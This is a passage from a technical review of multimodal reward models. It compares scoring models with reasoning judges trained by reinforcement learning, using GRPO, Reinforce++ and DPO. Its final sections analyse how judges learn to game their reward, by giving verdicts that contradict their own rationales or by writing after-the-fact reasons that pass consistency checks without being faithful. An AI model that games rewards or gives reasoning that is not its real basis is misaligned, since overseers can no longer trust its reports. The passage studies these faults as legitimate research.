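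In *MSRL*, comparing the discriminative model with the trained bare-label judge isolates the effect of scoring responses rather than generating a judgement. The discriminative model is 2.5 points better on VL-RewardBench and 4.8 points worse on Multimodal RewardBench. Nearly all of the gap on Multimodal RewardBench comes from the safety category. Over the other six categories, the discriminative model averages 68.1% and the bare-label judge 68.3%.

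Rationales trained by reinforcement learning make a larger difference. Safety and coding account for about 70% of R1-Reward's lead on Multimodal RewardBench, but it also scores higher in the other five categories, by an average of 7.3 points. Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support their statement that the discriminative model is generally comparable or better on visual question answering, general questions and hallucination. It scores higher on the general questions in VL-RewardBench (79.8% to 63.8%), but lower on that benchmark's hallucination pairs (78.4% to 85.7%) and on general correctness in Multimodal RewardBench (65.1% to 77.5%).

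The discriminative model's win on VL-RewardBench also depends on its scoring head. With a single linear layer, it scored 70.3%, slightly below R1-Reward's 71.4%. Zhang and colleagues chose the two-layer SiLU head because it did best on this benchmark and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. R1-Reward's VL-RewardBench results are identical to those published in *R1-Reward*, which suggests that they tuned the discriminative model but reused the published results for R1-Reward.

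Every model was trained on the same preference labels, but R1-Reward had advantages of its own. Unlike the discriminative and bare-label models, it was also trained on rationales that GPT-4o wrote for each pair. It then made five more passes over the harder pairs during reinforcement learning.

### Why Zhang and colleagues chose scores

In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues chose to develop the discriminative model further, although R1-Reward had the higher average. One reason was cost, and they also report that R1-Reward is very sensitive to the wording of its prompt and the order of the two answers. The other reason was that they believed generative models lead on safety and coding because of pretrained knowledge, and that suitable data could give a discriminative model the same knowledge.

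The table supports this explanation for safety, where the bare-label judge got 77.6% before any preference training, while the trained discriminative model fell below chance. On coding, however, the untrained judge got only 59.6%, and the score was 57.4% after training to imitate rationales. It rose to 79.6% only with reinforcement learning, so R1-Reward's skill at judging code can hardly come from pretrained knowledge alone.

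Zhang and colleagues also trained separate discriminative models on different datasets, which indirectly tests their prediction. The model trained on MMPR, a large multimodal dataset, scored 97.7% on safety, and the one trained on Tulu-3, which contains only text, scored 94.7%. A discriminative model can evidently learn to judge safety if its data cover the subject. No single dataset did much to improve performance on coding, and the final BaseReward model, trained on 2.8 million pairs, still scored only 50.3% on it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of coding data. They may be right, but confirming it would require training a discriminative model on such data.

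### The reply from the other side

Supporters of reasoning judges argue that scores have a more basic problem than missing data. A label records which answer won but not why. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on text models, a Bradley-Terry model has to infer the reasons from patterns across many similar examples, and without reasoning it tends to learn surface features that correlate with winning.

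One such shortcut is to prefer longer answers. A judge that writes a rationale can in principle check the answer against the image before giving its final label, but its training also rewards that label, so it can learn shortcuts too.

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation. Their judge beat both the discriminative and the critic-based baselines even before reinforcement learning, which they attribute mainly to the judge reading both answers together. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the judge also learned from written rationales. And in *BaseReward*, the bare-label judge also reads both answers together but does no better than the discriminative model outside safety.

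A model can also compare answers directly without writing anything. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a discriminative model that reads all the candidate answers in one sequence, separated by markers, and scores them all in a single pass. If the benefit comes from direct comparison, this design should provide it with much less compute than a written judgement needs. Training this model, a bare-label judge and an ordinary scoring model on the same pairs would separate the two explanations.

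### Partly matched tests from 2026

*RationalRewards* (2026) presents a reasoning judge for generated and edited images. The judge has 8 billion parameters and beat every open-source scoring model it was compared with on three benchmarks. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B also beat earlier scoring models, so the improvement does not depend on one backbone. But the judge and the scoring models were trained on different data, so the effect of generating a judgement instead of a score is unclear.

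*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a cleaner experiment on a narrower question. It trains a reward model for image editing partly on language, and varies the weight of that language supervision while reporting accuracy on two benchmarks:

| Weight of language supervision | EditReward-Bench (%) | MMRB2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| 0.3 | 83.2 | 68.3 |
| 0.5 | 84.3 | 68.9 |
| 0.7 | 85.1 | 69.3 |
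| 0.9 | 84.7 | 70.9 |

Language supervision improves accuracy by almost six points on each benchmark. The full title describes the aim as "internalizing" chain-of-thought reasoning for efficiency. On this evidence, some of the benefit of written reasoning may come from training on it, in which case a developer could avoid generating a rationale with every verdict.

The same work compares its model with EditReward and EditScore, which are also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its model scored 83.7% on EditReward-Bench, against published scores of 79.2% for EditReward and 72.2% for EditScore. All three models share a backbone, but the comparison relies on the competitors' scores as reported, so it is weaker evidence than the test of different weights.

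### Evidence from text models

Far more preference data exists for text, and it has made scoring models very strong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a family of Bradley-Terry models trained on SynPref-40M, a large collection of preference pairs. The best 8-billion-parameter version averaged 88.6% over seven benchmarks, higher than all the earlier models tested, including language models used as judges and generative reward models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9%, slightly above the 70.5% of an older Skywork scoring model with 27 billion parameters.

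These results show how much a scoring model can gain from better data, but they don't compare scores with generated judgements, because no generative judge was trained on the same collection. The backbone also matters. With 8 billion parameters, the version built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8% and the version built on Qwen3 averaged 79.3%. That 6.5-point gap is larger than all but one of the twelve gaps between the two forms in *MSRL*.

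*RM-R1* (2025) supports the use of reasoning. Its 14-billion-parameter judge beat scoring models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters on average. The backbone had learned to reason from 800,000 examples before it was trained as a judge, which gave it a considerable advantage. *RM-R1* also reports that earlier critique-writing models did worse than scoring models, and attributes this to their reliance on unstructured, self-generated reasoning.

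Model size also seems to matter. *Think Twice* (2025), which trains judges to examine an answer in two rounds, found that models that write a critique before scoring do not consistently beat scoring models. RM-R1 and related reasoning judges beat both kinds once they had more than 14 billion parameters, but JudgeLRM, a reasoning judge with 7 billion parameters, did worse than even the weaker scoring models. Most of the multimodal judges compared here have 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with the two-round method beat a 70-billion-parameter scoring model on average.

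In matched tests on text, reward models that reason mostly do better than scoring models when the test data are unfamiliar, as in Mahan and colleagues' experiments. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) also found that a scoring model tends to overfit and generalizes poorly to data from other sources.

In the remedy proposed there, called LatentRM, one model writes reasoning, and a second model reads it and scores the answer. The first model is rewarded when its reasoning helps the second predict human preferences. LatentRM outperformed a purely generative reward model, which suggests that reasoning can help even when the verdict is a score rather than text.

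### The control missing from *MSRL*

In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues report 75.9% on VL-RewardBench for their full method at 8 billion parameters, compared with 64.3% for the discriminative baseline. This 11.6-point gap is weaker evidence for generative judges than it looks, because the full method was also trained on 40,000 text examples with rationales and then on 400,000 text pairs, and neither baseline was trained on any of these.

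A discriminative model could have used the 400,000 pairs unchanged, since the Bradley-Terry loss needs only two answers and a label. The pairs would probably have improved the model, because Zhang and colleagues found that text pairs can improve a scoring model's judgements about images.

A test by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Without any of the initial text-only training, their method scored 68.8%, down 7.1 points. That is still 4.5 points above the discriminative baseline, but their method was also helped by image captions written by GPT-5, which the baseline did not receive.

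The comparison lacks a discriminative model trained on the 400,000 text pairs and then on the 20,000 multimodal ones. If the text pairs helped the discriminative model as much as text-only training helped the judge, it would reach 71.4%. Written reasoning, reinforcement learning and the captions would then account for 4.5 points of the gap between the two models, instead of 11.6.

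## Training a judge by reinforcement learning on labelled image pairs

Reinforcement learning made the largest difference in the comparisons of reasoning judges so far. It needs only the same labelled pairs as a scoring model. For each pair, the judge generates several rationales and learns from those that lead to the correct verdict.

### Turning a label into a reward

The judge is instructed to write a rationale between one pair of markers and a verdict between another. A short program then scores the output. In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues give 1 point for the required format and 1 point for naming the answer labelled as preferred, for a total of up to 2.

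For the photograph of the hat, the annotator chose description A. An output that compares the two descriptions and names A gets a reward of 2, while one that names B gets 1. An output that breaks off before the verdict gets 0, because the program has nothing to compare with the label.

This is RLVR, the method developers also use for mathematics and code. The check is just as exact, but the answer key is less reliable, since a preference label records somebody's opinion and may be wrong.

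The program also does not check the rationale, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful comparison. With two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem for a judge of generated videos by requiring a verdict on each of several dimensions as well as an overall verdict. Ties are allowed, so each verdict has three options, and d dimensions plus the overall verdict give 3^(d+1) possible answers. With three dimensions there are 81, so a guess rarely gets every verdict right.

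Half of VR-Thinker's accuracy reward comes from the overall verdict and half from the share of dimensions judged correctly. A judge that picks the right video but judges only one of three dimensions correctly earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.67. In the paper's tests, this mix worked better than either half alone. It requires a label for every dimension, but most preference datasets record only the winner.

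### One group of eight outputs

GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same pair and compares their rewards. The advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the judge writes eight outputs about the hat:

| Outputs | Format | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct | Right | 2 | +0.71 |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | 1 | −0.71 |
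| 1 | Malformed | Wrong | 0 | −2.12 |

The rewards add up to 12, so the mean is 1.5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4, which gives a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. A right verdict is 0.5 above the mean and gets 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71. The malformed output is 1.5 below the mean and gets −2.12.

Training then adjusts the judge's weights to maximise, on average over all pairs,

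(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min[ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

G is the number of outputs in the group, here eight. The inner sum runs over the tokens of output o_i, and dividing by the number of tokens, |o_i|, keeps a long rationale from counting more in total than a short one. ρ_it is the current judge's probability for token t divided by the judge's probability for that token when the output was generated. This ratio starts at 1 and changes as training updates the weights.

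Without clipping, the objective for each token is ρ × A. Maximizing it raises the token's probability when the advantage A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. Every token in an output has the same advantage, so if a rationale makes four good observations about the hat and then names the wrong description, training lowers the probability of the good observations along with that of the mistake.

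The clip limits how far one batch of outputs can move the judge. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a successful output had a probability of 0.50. Raising the probability above 0.60, where ρ is 1.2, brings no further benefit. For a token in a failed output, the benefit stops when the probability falls to 0.40. But if that token's probability rises instead, the minimum is the unclipped term and the penalty keeps growing, which is one source of unstable training.

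The last term is the usual KL penalty, and its reference model is normally the judge as it was before this stage. UnifiedReward-Think, a judge for both images and video, uses groups of eight and sets β to 0.04.

### Pairs that teach nothing

If all eight outputs earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The eight rationales then contribute nothing to the update, and only the KL penalty still changes the weights.

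This happens often. Assume that every output is well formed and that the judge is right with probability p each time, independently. The chance that a group of G outputs all get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Chance of a right verdict | Uniform group, 8 outputs | Uniform group, 4 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 96.1% |

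The figures are the same for a judge that is wrong 95% of the time. Pairs are therefore useful for GRPO when the judge gets them right only some of the time. A developer who trains on every pair will use much of the computation on pairs that the judge already gets right consistently.

When a group has both right and wrong outputs, GRPO gives more weight to each output of the rarer kind. If only one of eight well-formed outputs is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If seven are right, they get +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65.

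The format reward matters mainly at the start of training, because once every output is well formed, it adds 1 to every reward and cancels out. Before then, it can reinforce wrong verdicts. If seven well-formed outputs name the wrong answer and the eighth is malformed, the seven each get an advantage of +0.38 for their formatting. This is one reason to teach the format before reinforcement learning begins.

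### The three stages of UnifiedReward-Think

UnifiedReward-Think builds on UnifiedReward, which Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*. They argued that learning several visual tasks together would improve a model's judgement on each. The developers' model card, *UnifiedReward 7b* on Hugging Face, describes a model based on LLaVA-OneVision-7B that can either rank two candidates or score one. It outputs its judgement directly, with little or no reasoning.

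*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts teaching its model to reason with a cold start on about 5,000 rationales that GPT-4o wrote for pairs of generated images. This set covers only one of the four kinds of judging because its purpose is to teach the format of a rationale. UnifiedReward already had some ability to judge the other tasks.

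A cold start helps because reinforcement learning can reinforce only outputs the judge already produces occasionally. If 5% of its outputs are well formed and correct, a group of eight has only a 34% chance of containing at least one such output.

In the second stage, the judge wrote rationales for a much larger set of pairs covering image and video tasks. The developers kept the rationales that reached the labelled verdict and fine-tuned the judge on them, a procedure called rejection sampling. This requires no human-written rationales and extends the reasoning format to tasks for which GPT-4o supplied no examples.

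The weakness of this stage is that its filter keeps correct guesses. On a pair that the judge can't evaluate, about half of its rationales will still end in the right label, and fine-tuning then trains the judge to imitate them. Mahan and colleagues' text judge gained nothing from imitating its own successful rationales.

VR-Thinker follows the same three stages but filters more strictly, keeping a rationale only if its overall verdict and its judgement on every dimension are correct. Its developers removed stages one at a time and found that GRPO contributed most to accuracy, followed by rejection sampling and then the cold start, which used 1,200 GPT-4o examples. They think rejection sampling helps by making good rationales common enough for GRPO to find. The stricter filter may be why rejection sampling worked better for them than for Mahan and colleagues, though the two projects differ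 in many other ways.

The third stage of UnifiedReward-Think applies GRPO to the pairs that the judge got wrong in the second stage. Selecting pairs by difficulty this way takes little extra compute, since the judge has already attempted them all. Suppose it attempts 10,000 easy pairs and gets 95% right, and attempts 1,000 hard pairs and gets half right. It will get about 500 of each wrong. If it trained on all 11,000 pairs, about 60% of groups would be uniform, with answers that are all right or all wrong. Training on only the 1,000 it got wrong cuts this to about 34%.

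Two later papers measured how much more accurate the reasoning version is. The first four rows below come from *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from *VR-Thinker*.

| Test | UnifiedReward (%) | UnifiedReward-Think (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, generated images | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generated images | 60.0 | 66.0 |
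| GenAI-Bench, generated video | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| MJ-Bench-Video, generated video | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| VideoGen-RewardBench, generated video | 78.6 | 79.1 |

The reasoning version scores higher on all five tests, by 0.5 to 6.0 points, when ties are excluded. VR-Thinker reports that with ties counted on MJ-Bench-Video, the reasoning version scored slightly lower, at 62.8% against 63.3%. The gains also combine the effects of written reasoning, reinforcement learning and extra training on labelled pairs, so they don't show how much the reasoning itself contributed.

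The name now covers several models, which makes results harder to compare. The developers' Hugging Face page lists versions built on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, tested the 3.0 versions on VURB, their benchmark of 2,100 pairs of long answers about video. Long reasoning brought almost no benefit on this harder material. With eight judgements per pair, the reasoning version scored 54.3% and the pairwise version without long reasoning scored 54.0%.

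### Does reasoning improve verdicts given without it?

UnifiedReward-Think also makes the bolder claim that a judge that has learned to reason will give better verdicts even when it answers directly, which would save the compute needed to write a rationale each time.

The mechanism is plausible. To write that the hat is blue, not green as in description B, the judge has to represent the hat's colour and compare it with the text. Training on many such rationales changes the same weights that produce the direct verdict, so the judge may make the comparison internally even when it writes no rationale.

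However, better direct verdicts than UnifiedReward's would not prove this, because the later model has also had more training on preference labels. The proper control is a judge that starts from UnifiedReward and is trained with GRPO on the same pairs but outputs only a label, so it learns from the labels without practising reasoning.

GRPO adds little to training with a label-token loss when the judge outputs only a label. If the judge gives the correct label with probability p, its average accuracy reward is p, so GRPO raises p. Minimizing the label-token loss, −log p, also raises p, and does so more strongly when p is low. When the judge also writes a rationale, GRPO can discover which observations tend to lead to the right verdict, information that the preference label alone does not contain.

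The gains from language supervision in *Joint Reward Modeling* give the claim some indirect support, since that model judged edited images and had a scoring layer.

Wei and colleagues trained a judge by GRPO on video preferences and found that it also became better at answering questions about videos, gaining 6.6% on the Video-Holmes test. But about 4,000 of the judge's 35,000 training pairs came from the Video-Holmes training set, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar questions.

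### Learning from the pairs GPT-4o missed

For R1-Reward's cold start, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o rationales for 200,000 pairs, forty times as many as UnifiedReward-Think used. They gave GPT-4o up to three attempts at each pair and recorded how many it needed to match the label. They then used only the pairs that GPT-4o missed at least once for reinforcement learning.

The number of attempts is a crude measure of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its sampling, to 0, so a second attempt will usually be almost identical to the first. The count therefore mostly separates the pairs that GPT-4o gets right on the first attempt from the ones it doesn't, and barely distinguishes finer degrees of difficulty.

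GPT-4o's mistakes are only an indirect guide to which pairs R1-Reward needs to train on. UnifiedReward-Think's developers selected pairs that their own judge had misjudged, which should match its weaknesses better. But Zhang and colleagues got their difficulty ratings as a by-product of collecting rationales, and could choose the data for both stages before training anything.

When Wei and colleagues reused the reinforcement learning set, they listed it as 17,000 pairs, about 8.5% of the original 200,000. Five passes over 17,000 pairs make 85,000 examples, fewer than half the number in the cold start. Reinforcement learning still took longer, at 12 hours on four H800 processors compared with 8 hours for the cold start, because the judge has to write its own rationales before it can learn from them.

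R1-Reward uses a modified form of Reinforce++ instead of GRPO. Reinforce++ compares each reward with the average over the whole batch instead of the average over outputs for the same pair. Verdicts on an easy pair can therefore have a small positive advantage even when all of them are right. But easy data can also destabilise training, because a rare mistake in a batch of correct verdicts gets an extreme advantage.

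Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning without a cold start gave poor and unstable results, but this may depend on the backbone. Wei and colleagues skipped the cold start for VideoGRM, a video judge built on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They ran GRPO for one pass over 245,000 pairs, with four outputs per pair and a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on VURB rose from 52.4% to 59.3%, so a backbone that already follows instructions well can apparently do without example rationales.

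The same project trained a discriminative model, VideoDRM, on the same pairs from the same backbone, and it reached 63.8%. With only the 35,000 video pairs, the gap was wider, at 62.5% to 54.0%. On a second benchmark the two models were nearly equal, at 64.7% and 64.6%. VideoDRM made three passes over the data and VideoGRM only one. Still, with the same pairs and backbone, reinforcement learning with rationales brought no advantage over predicting a score directly. A cold start might have helped VideoGRM, but Wei and colleagues did not report a version with one.

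### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Selecting pairs where a good judge disagrees with the label also selects mislabelled pairs. When GPT-4o disagrees with a label, the pair may be difficult or the label may be wrong.

Selecting the pairs where GPT-4o disagrees with the label can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose 5% of 200,000 labels are wrong, and GPT-4o picks the truly better answer 90% of the time whether or not the label is correct. It will disagree with 10% of the 190,000 correct labels, which is 19,000, and with 90% of the 10,000 wrong ones, which is 9,000. The selected set then has 28,000 pairs, 32% of them mislabelled. The percentages are invented, but any selection by disagreement concentrates errors like this unless the checker makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

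GRPO offers some protection against the clearest labelling errors. If the judge always picks the truly better answer on a mislabelled pair, all its outputs earn the same low reward and it learns nothing from the pair. But a mislabelled pair does harm when the judge's verdicts are split. Suppose seven of eight verdicts are right and one is wrong. Only the wrong verdict matches the bad label, and because GRPO favours rare successes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while the seven good rationales get −0.38 each.

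Some pairs are worth keeping even though GPT-4o disagrees with their labels, such as the unsolvable geometry question it misjudged in MM-RLHF, the dataset that supplied about half of R1-Reward's pairs. If developers discarded every pair that GPT-4o misses, the judge could never learn to do better than GPT-4o. R1-Reward's accuracy rose by about seven points during reinforcement learning, so any errors in its hard set did not outweigh the useful pairs. Training a version on a hand-checked sample of the same set would show how much any errors reduced accuracy.

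Wei and colleagues use questions with known answers so that the labels don't rely on opinions. They mark a response as preferred if it reaches the correct answer and as rejected otherwise. They also drop responses whose reasoning conflicts with their final answer, because a right answer reached by bad reasoning would be a misleading example.

Three people reviewed the benchmark's pairs, which were built in a similar way, for such conflicts and removed any pair that even one of them questioned. This cut the set by 14%, from 2,450 pairs to 2,100. Only another model checked the training pairs, so some probably still have this fault. The method also cannot supply labels for tasks with no correct answer, such as choosing the better picture of a monk among broken statues.

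### Learning from pairs the judge always gets right

UnifiedReward-Flex (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of its predecessor, UnifiedReward-Think, and changes both the cold start and the final stage. GPT-5.2 wrote 90,000 rationales to train it, half about images and half about videos, and chose criteria to suit each prompt. For example, for a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin (a mythical animal), the trained judge adds a heading for narrative and interaction to its usual ones.

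The final stage replaces GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs without computing advantages. The judge writes two evaluations of the same pair of images. If only one reaches the labelled verdict, that one is preferred. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log-probability of the preferred evaluation − change in log-probability of the rejected one]),

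where each change is measured from a frozen copy of the judge after supervised training. The loss falls as the judge makes the preferred evaluation more likely relative to the other.

If both evaluations reach the right verdict, a model trained by GRPO with the simple two-part reward would learn nothing from them. UnifiedReward-Flex instead has GPT-5.2 pick the evaluation with better reasoning, and people check its choices. If both evaluations are wrong, UnifiedReward-Flex discards the pair, which UnifiedReward-Think would have treated as useful for its last training stage.

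Discarding pairs where both evaluations contradict the label also removes many wrong labels. If the judge picks the truly better answer 90% of the time on a mislabelled pair, both evaluations contradict the label 81% of the time, and the pair is discarded. A correctly labelled pair on which the judge is right half the time is discarded only 25% of the time. However, the judge also gets no training on the pairs it most often gets wrong.

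The ablation suggests that the comparisons between two correct evaluations are useful:

| Training | GenAI-Bench, images (%) | Multimodal RewardBench 2 (%) | GenAI-Bench, video (%) | MJ-Bench-Video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 71.5 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| With DPO, but no pairs of correct evaluations | 72.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| Full DPO | 73.4 | 69.2 | 82.5 | 72.0 |

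On three of the four tests, adding the pairs of correct evaluations accounted for more than half of the gain from DPO. Some of this may come from more training pairs, since the ablation did not hold their number constant. Using these pairs also makes training depend on a larger model's judgment again, because no program can check which of two correct rationales is better.

*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles uniform groups by moving the verdict out of the sampled text and into a scoring layer. Its video judge, DeScore, writes a rationale about one video, and the scoring layer then turns the video and the rationale into a number. GRPO trains the rationale, while the Bradley-Terry loss trains the score on pairs of videos. The human labels therefore still train the score when every rationale in a group earns the same reward.

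DeScore also uses a different cold start, because its scoring layer is new and has to learn to use a rationale. The first stage trains this layer with the Bradley-Terry loss on rationales collected in advance. Training randomly hides the rationale, so the model must sometimes score the video alone and cannot rely entirely on the text.

DeScore rewards rationales for their format, the share of detailed scores that match reference labels, and their length. The length reward is 0 below 500 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,000. Wang, Li and colleagues say that it also discourages excessive length, but their formula never falls after 2,000 tokens. It therefore rewards the judge for writing at least that much about every video, even when one sentence would be enough.

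## Preventing unstable training and reasoning that contradicts the verdict

Zhang and colleagues, who presented R1-Reward at ICLR 2026, found that training with unmodified Reinforce++ collapsed around step 150. The loss stopped being a valid number, and the judge filled its outputs with garbled text up to the length limit. They traced the instability to huge probability ratios and extreme advantages, both of which their modified algorithm, StableReinforce, limits.

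They also tackled the rationales that contradict their own verdicts, a fault that doesn't stop training and that a loss curve doesn't clearly show.

### Probability ratios near 20,000

Reinforce++ uses the same probability ratio and clipping as GRPO, so it also does not limit the penalty when a token from a failed output becomes more likely.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four tokens:

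| Log-probability now | Log-probability when written | Ratio | Advantage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −10 | 19,930 | −1 | 19,930 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 | −1 | 1.1 |
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| −0.1 | −5 | 134 | −0.5 | 67.1 |

The probability of the token in the top row has risen from about 0.005% to 90%. That token accounts for more than 99% of the total loss, so the other three tokens barely affect the update.

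Such jumps become more likely when a developer drops the KL penalty or makes several updates on the same batch of outputs, since both let the judge drift further from the version that generated those outputs. Zhang and colleagues set the initial KL coefficient to 0 for R1-Reward, so their runs started without this standard safeguard.

Their remedy, called pre-clipping, limits the difference between the log-probabilities before taking the exponential:

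ratio = exp(clip(log p_now − log p_then, log 0.001, log 1000)).

Clipping at this point prevents overflow, which happens when the exponential is too large for the computer to store. It also cuts the loss in the top row from 19,930 to 1,000. Their code uses the PyTorch library, in which a value outside the clip's limits passes no gradient, so the token has no direct effect on the weights.

That is safer than a huge correction, but it leaves the token that has gone most wrong uncorrected until the judge generates it again in a new output. The limit is also loose. A ratio of 134 is well below it, so the token in the bottom row still has about 60 times the influence of the one in the second row. Zhang and colleagues say a limit of 1,000 worked well and the exact value matters little.

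### One mistake among 255 correct verdicts

Reinforce++ standardises advantages over the whole batch, which becomes a problem late in training, when most verdicts are right. Suppose 255 of 256 outputs get a reward of 1 and one gets 0. The mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation is 0.062, so the wrong verdict has an advantage of about −16 and each right one has +0.06. The update then depends heavily on a single output, which may be a sensible verdict on a mislabelled pair.

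StableReinforce sets any advantage beyond three standard deviations to zero. The update therefore no longer penalizes the batch's only wrong verdict, whose advantage was −16. The correct verdicts keep their advantage of +0.06, so the update slightly reinforces all of them, including the lucky guesses.

The filter discards mistakes long before a batch becomes that lopsided. With two possible rewards, if k of n outputs are wrong, each wrong one gets an advantage of −√((n − k)/k), which is below −3 when fewer than a tenth of the outputs are wrong. In a batch of 256, the filter therefore drops every mistake when there are 25 or fewer, so a judge that is right more than 90% of the time stops learning from its errors. Training on hard pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did, should make such batches less common.

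They list GRPO among the algorithms with this problem, but small groups rule it out. After standardising, the n advantages in a group add up to 0 and their squares add up to n. If one advantage is a, the others add up to −a, and their squares add up to at least a²/(n − 1), which is the total when they are all equal. So

a² + a²/(n − 1) ≤ n, which gives |a| ≤ √(n − 1).

No advantage can exceed √7 (about 2.65) in a group of 8, or √255 (about 16) in a batch of 256. A cut-off of 3 would never remove anything from a group of ten or fewer, so the extreme advantages come from normalising over a whole batch.

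Another remedy, used in a variant called Dr. GRPO, is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The lone mistake would then get an advantage of −0.996 and stay in the batch. Zhang and colleagues object that extreme values can still dominate when rewards vary widely. But R1-Reward's rewards range only from 0 to 2, so no advantage could exceed 2 in magnitude.

### What the two fixes contribute

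Zhang and colleagues removed each fix in turn and tested the judge on VL-RewardBench:

| Version | General (%) | Hallucination (%) | Reasoning (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full StableReinforce | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 |
| Without the advantage filter | 63.4 | 77.5 | 62.4 | 69.0 |
| Without pre-clipping | 62.1 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| Cold start only | 59.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
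| Reinforce++ | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

Removing either fix made training less stable, and the outputs no longer settled at a shorter length. With both fixes in place, the average output ended about 15% shorter than the base model's. The versions with only one fix still beat the cold start, so either fix alone was enough to avoid a collapse. Most of the lost accuracy was on hallucination pairs, where removing either fix lowered accuracy by about eight points.

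The table gives one result per version, and the 3.0-point loss without the filter is only slightly more than chance could produce on 1,247 pairs. The table also doesn't show which fix matters more. The two reduced versions differ by 1.6 points overall but by no more than 1.4 in any category, which is impossible if overall accuracy is a weighted average of the category accuracies.

### Rationales that argue for the other answer

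Suppose the judge's rationale about the hat concludes that description B is better, but the judge then outputs A, the labelled answer. The usual reward gives this output the maximum score, so the judge learns to give verdicts that need not follow from its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues warn that the rationale could eventually turn into repetition or random noise.

They therefore had a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, check whether each rationale supports its verdict. The reward became

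reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format,

where each term is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails.

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, rationale agrees, well formed | 2.0 |
| Right verdict, rationale disagrees, well formed | 1.5 |
| Wrong verdict, well formed | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict, malformed | 0 |

Training rewards consistency between the reasoning and the verdict only when the verdict is correct. If consistency earned a separate bonus, the judge model could increase its reward by generating reasoning that supports a wrong verdict.

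The formula discourages contradictions, but a verdict that contradicts the rationale can still have the higher expected reward. Suppose the rationale favours B, but the judge has learned to assign probability q to the label being A. The expected reward is 0.5 + q for naming A and 0.5 + 1.5(1 − q) for naming B, so contradicting the rationale gives the higher expected reward whenever q is above 60%. Without the consistency reward, the threshold would be 50%.

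A judge that predicts the label A maximizes its reward, at 0.5 + 1.5q, by also writing a rationale for A. It can therefore pass the consistency check by predicting the label first and then generating reasons to fit. Such a rationale is consistent with the verdict but not faithful to it, because it isn't the actual basis for the verdict. The check also doesn't test whether the rationale's claims about the image are true and relevant.

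The checker is the same model that R1-Reward was built from. This choice may do little harm, because deciding which answer a text favours is easier than judging an image, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the checker's accuracy. They say removing the consistency reward caused so much hallucination that they could not get stable evaluation results. They give no score for that version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

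### Contradictions in other vision-language models

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same contradiction between reasoning and answer in models that answer questions about images. They trained four Qwen models with GRPO, rewarding only format and correct answers, and used GPT-5 to check about 719,000 outputs from different stages of training. Contradictions persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning, as one would expect if the models had learned shortcuts to the answer.

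Their remedy uses a small text classifier, trained on GPT-5's labels, to estimate the probability that the reasoning supports the answer. This takes less compute than running a language model on every output. They also standardise the consistency reward separately from the reward for correctness and format, because whichever reward varied more within a group would otherwise dominate the advantage.

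For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of inconsistent outputs on a puzzle test fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.6%. Smaller models improved less reliably. On MathVista, a visual math test, inconsistency in the 3-billion-parameter version rose from 10.1% to 15.1%.

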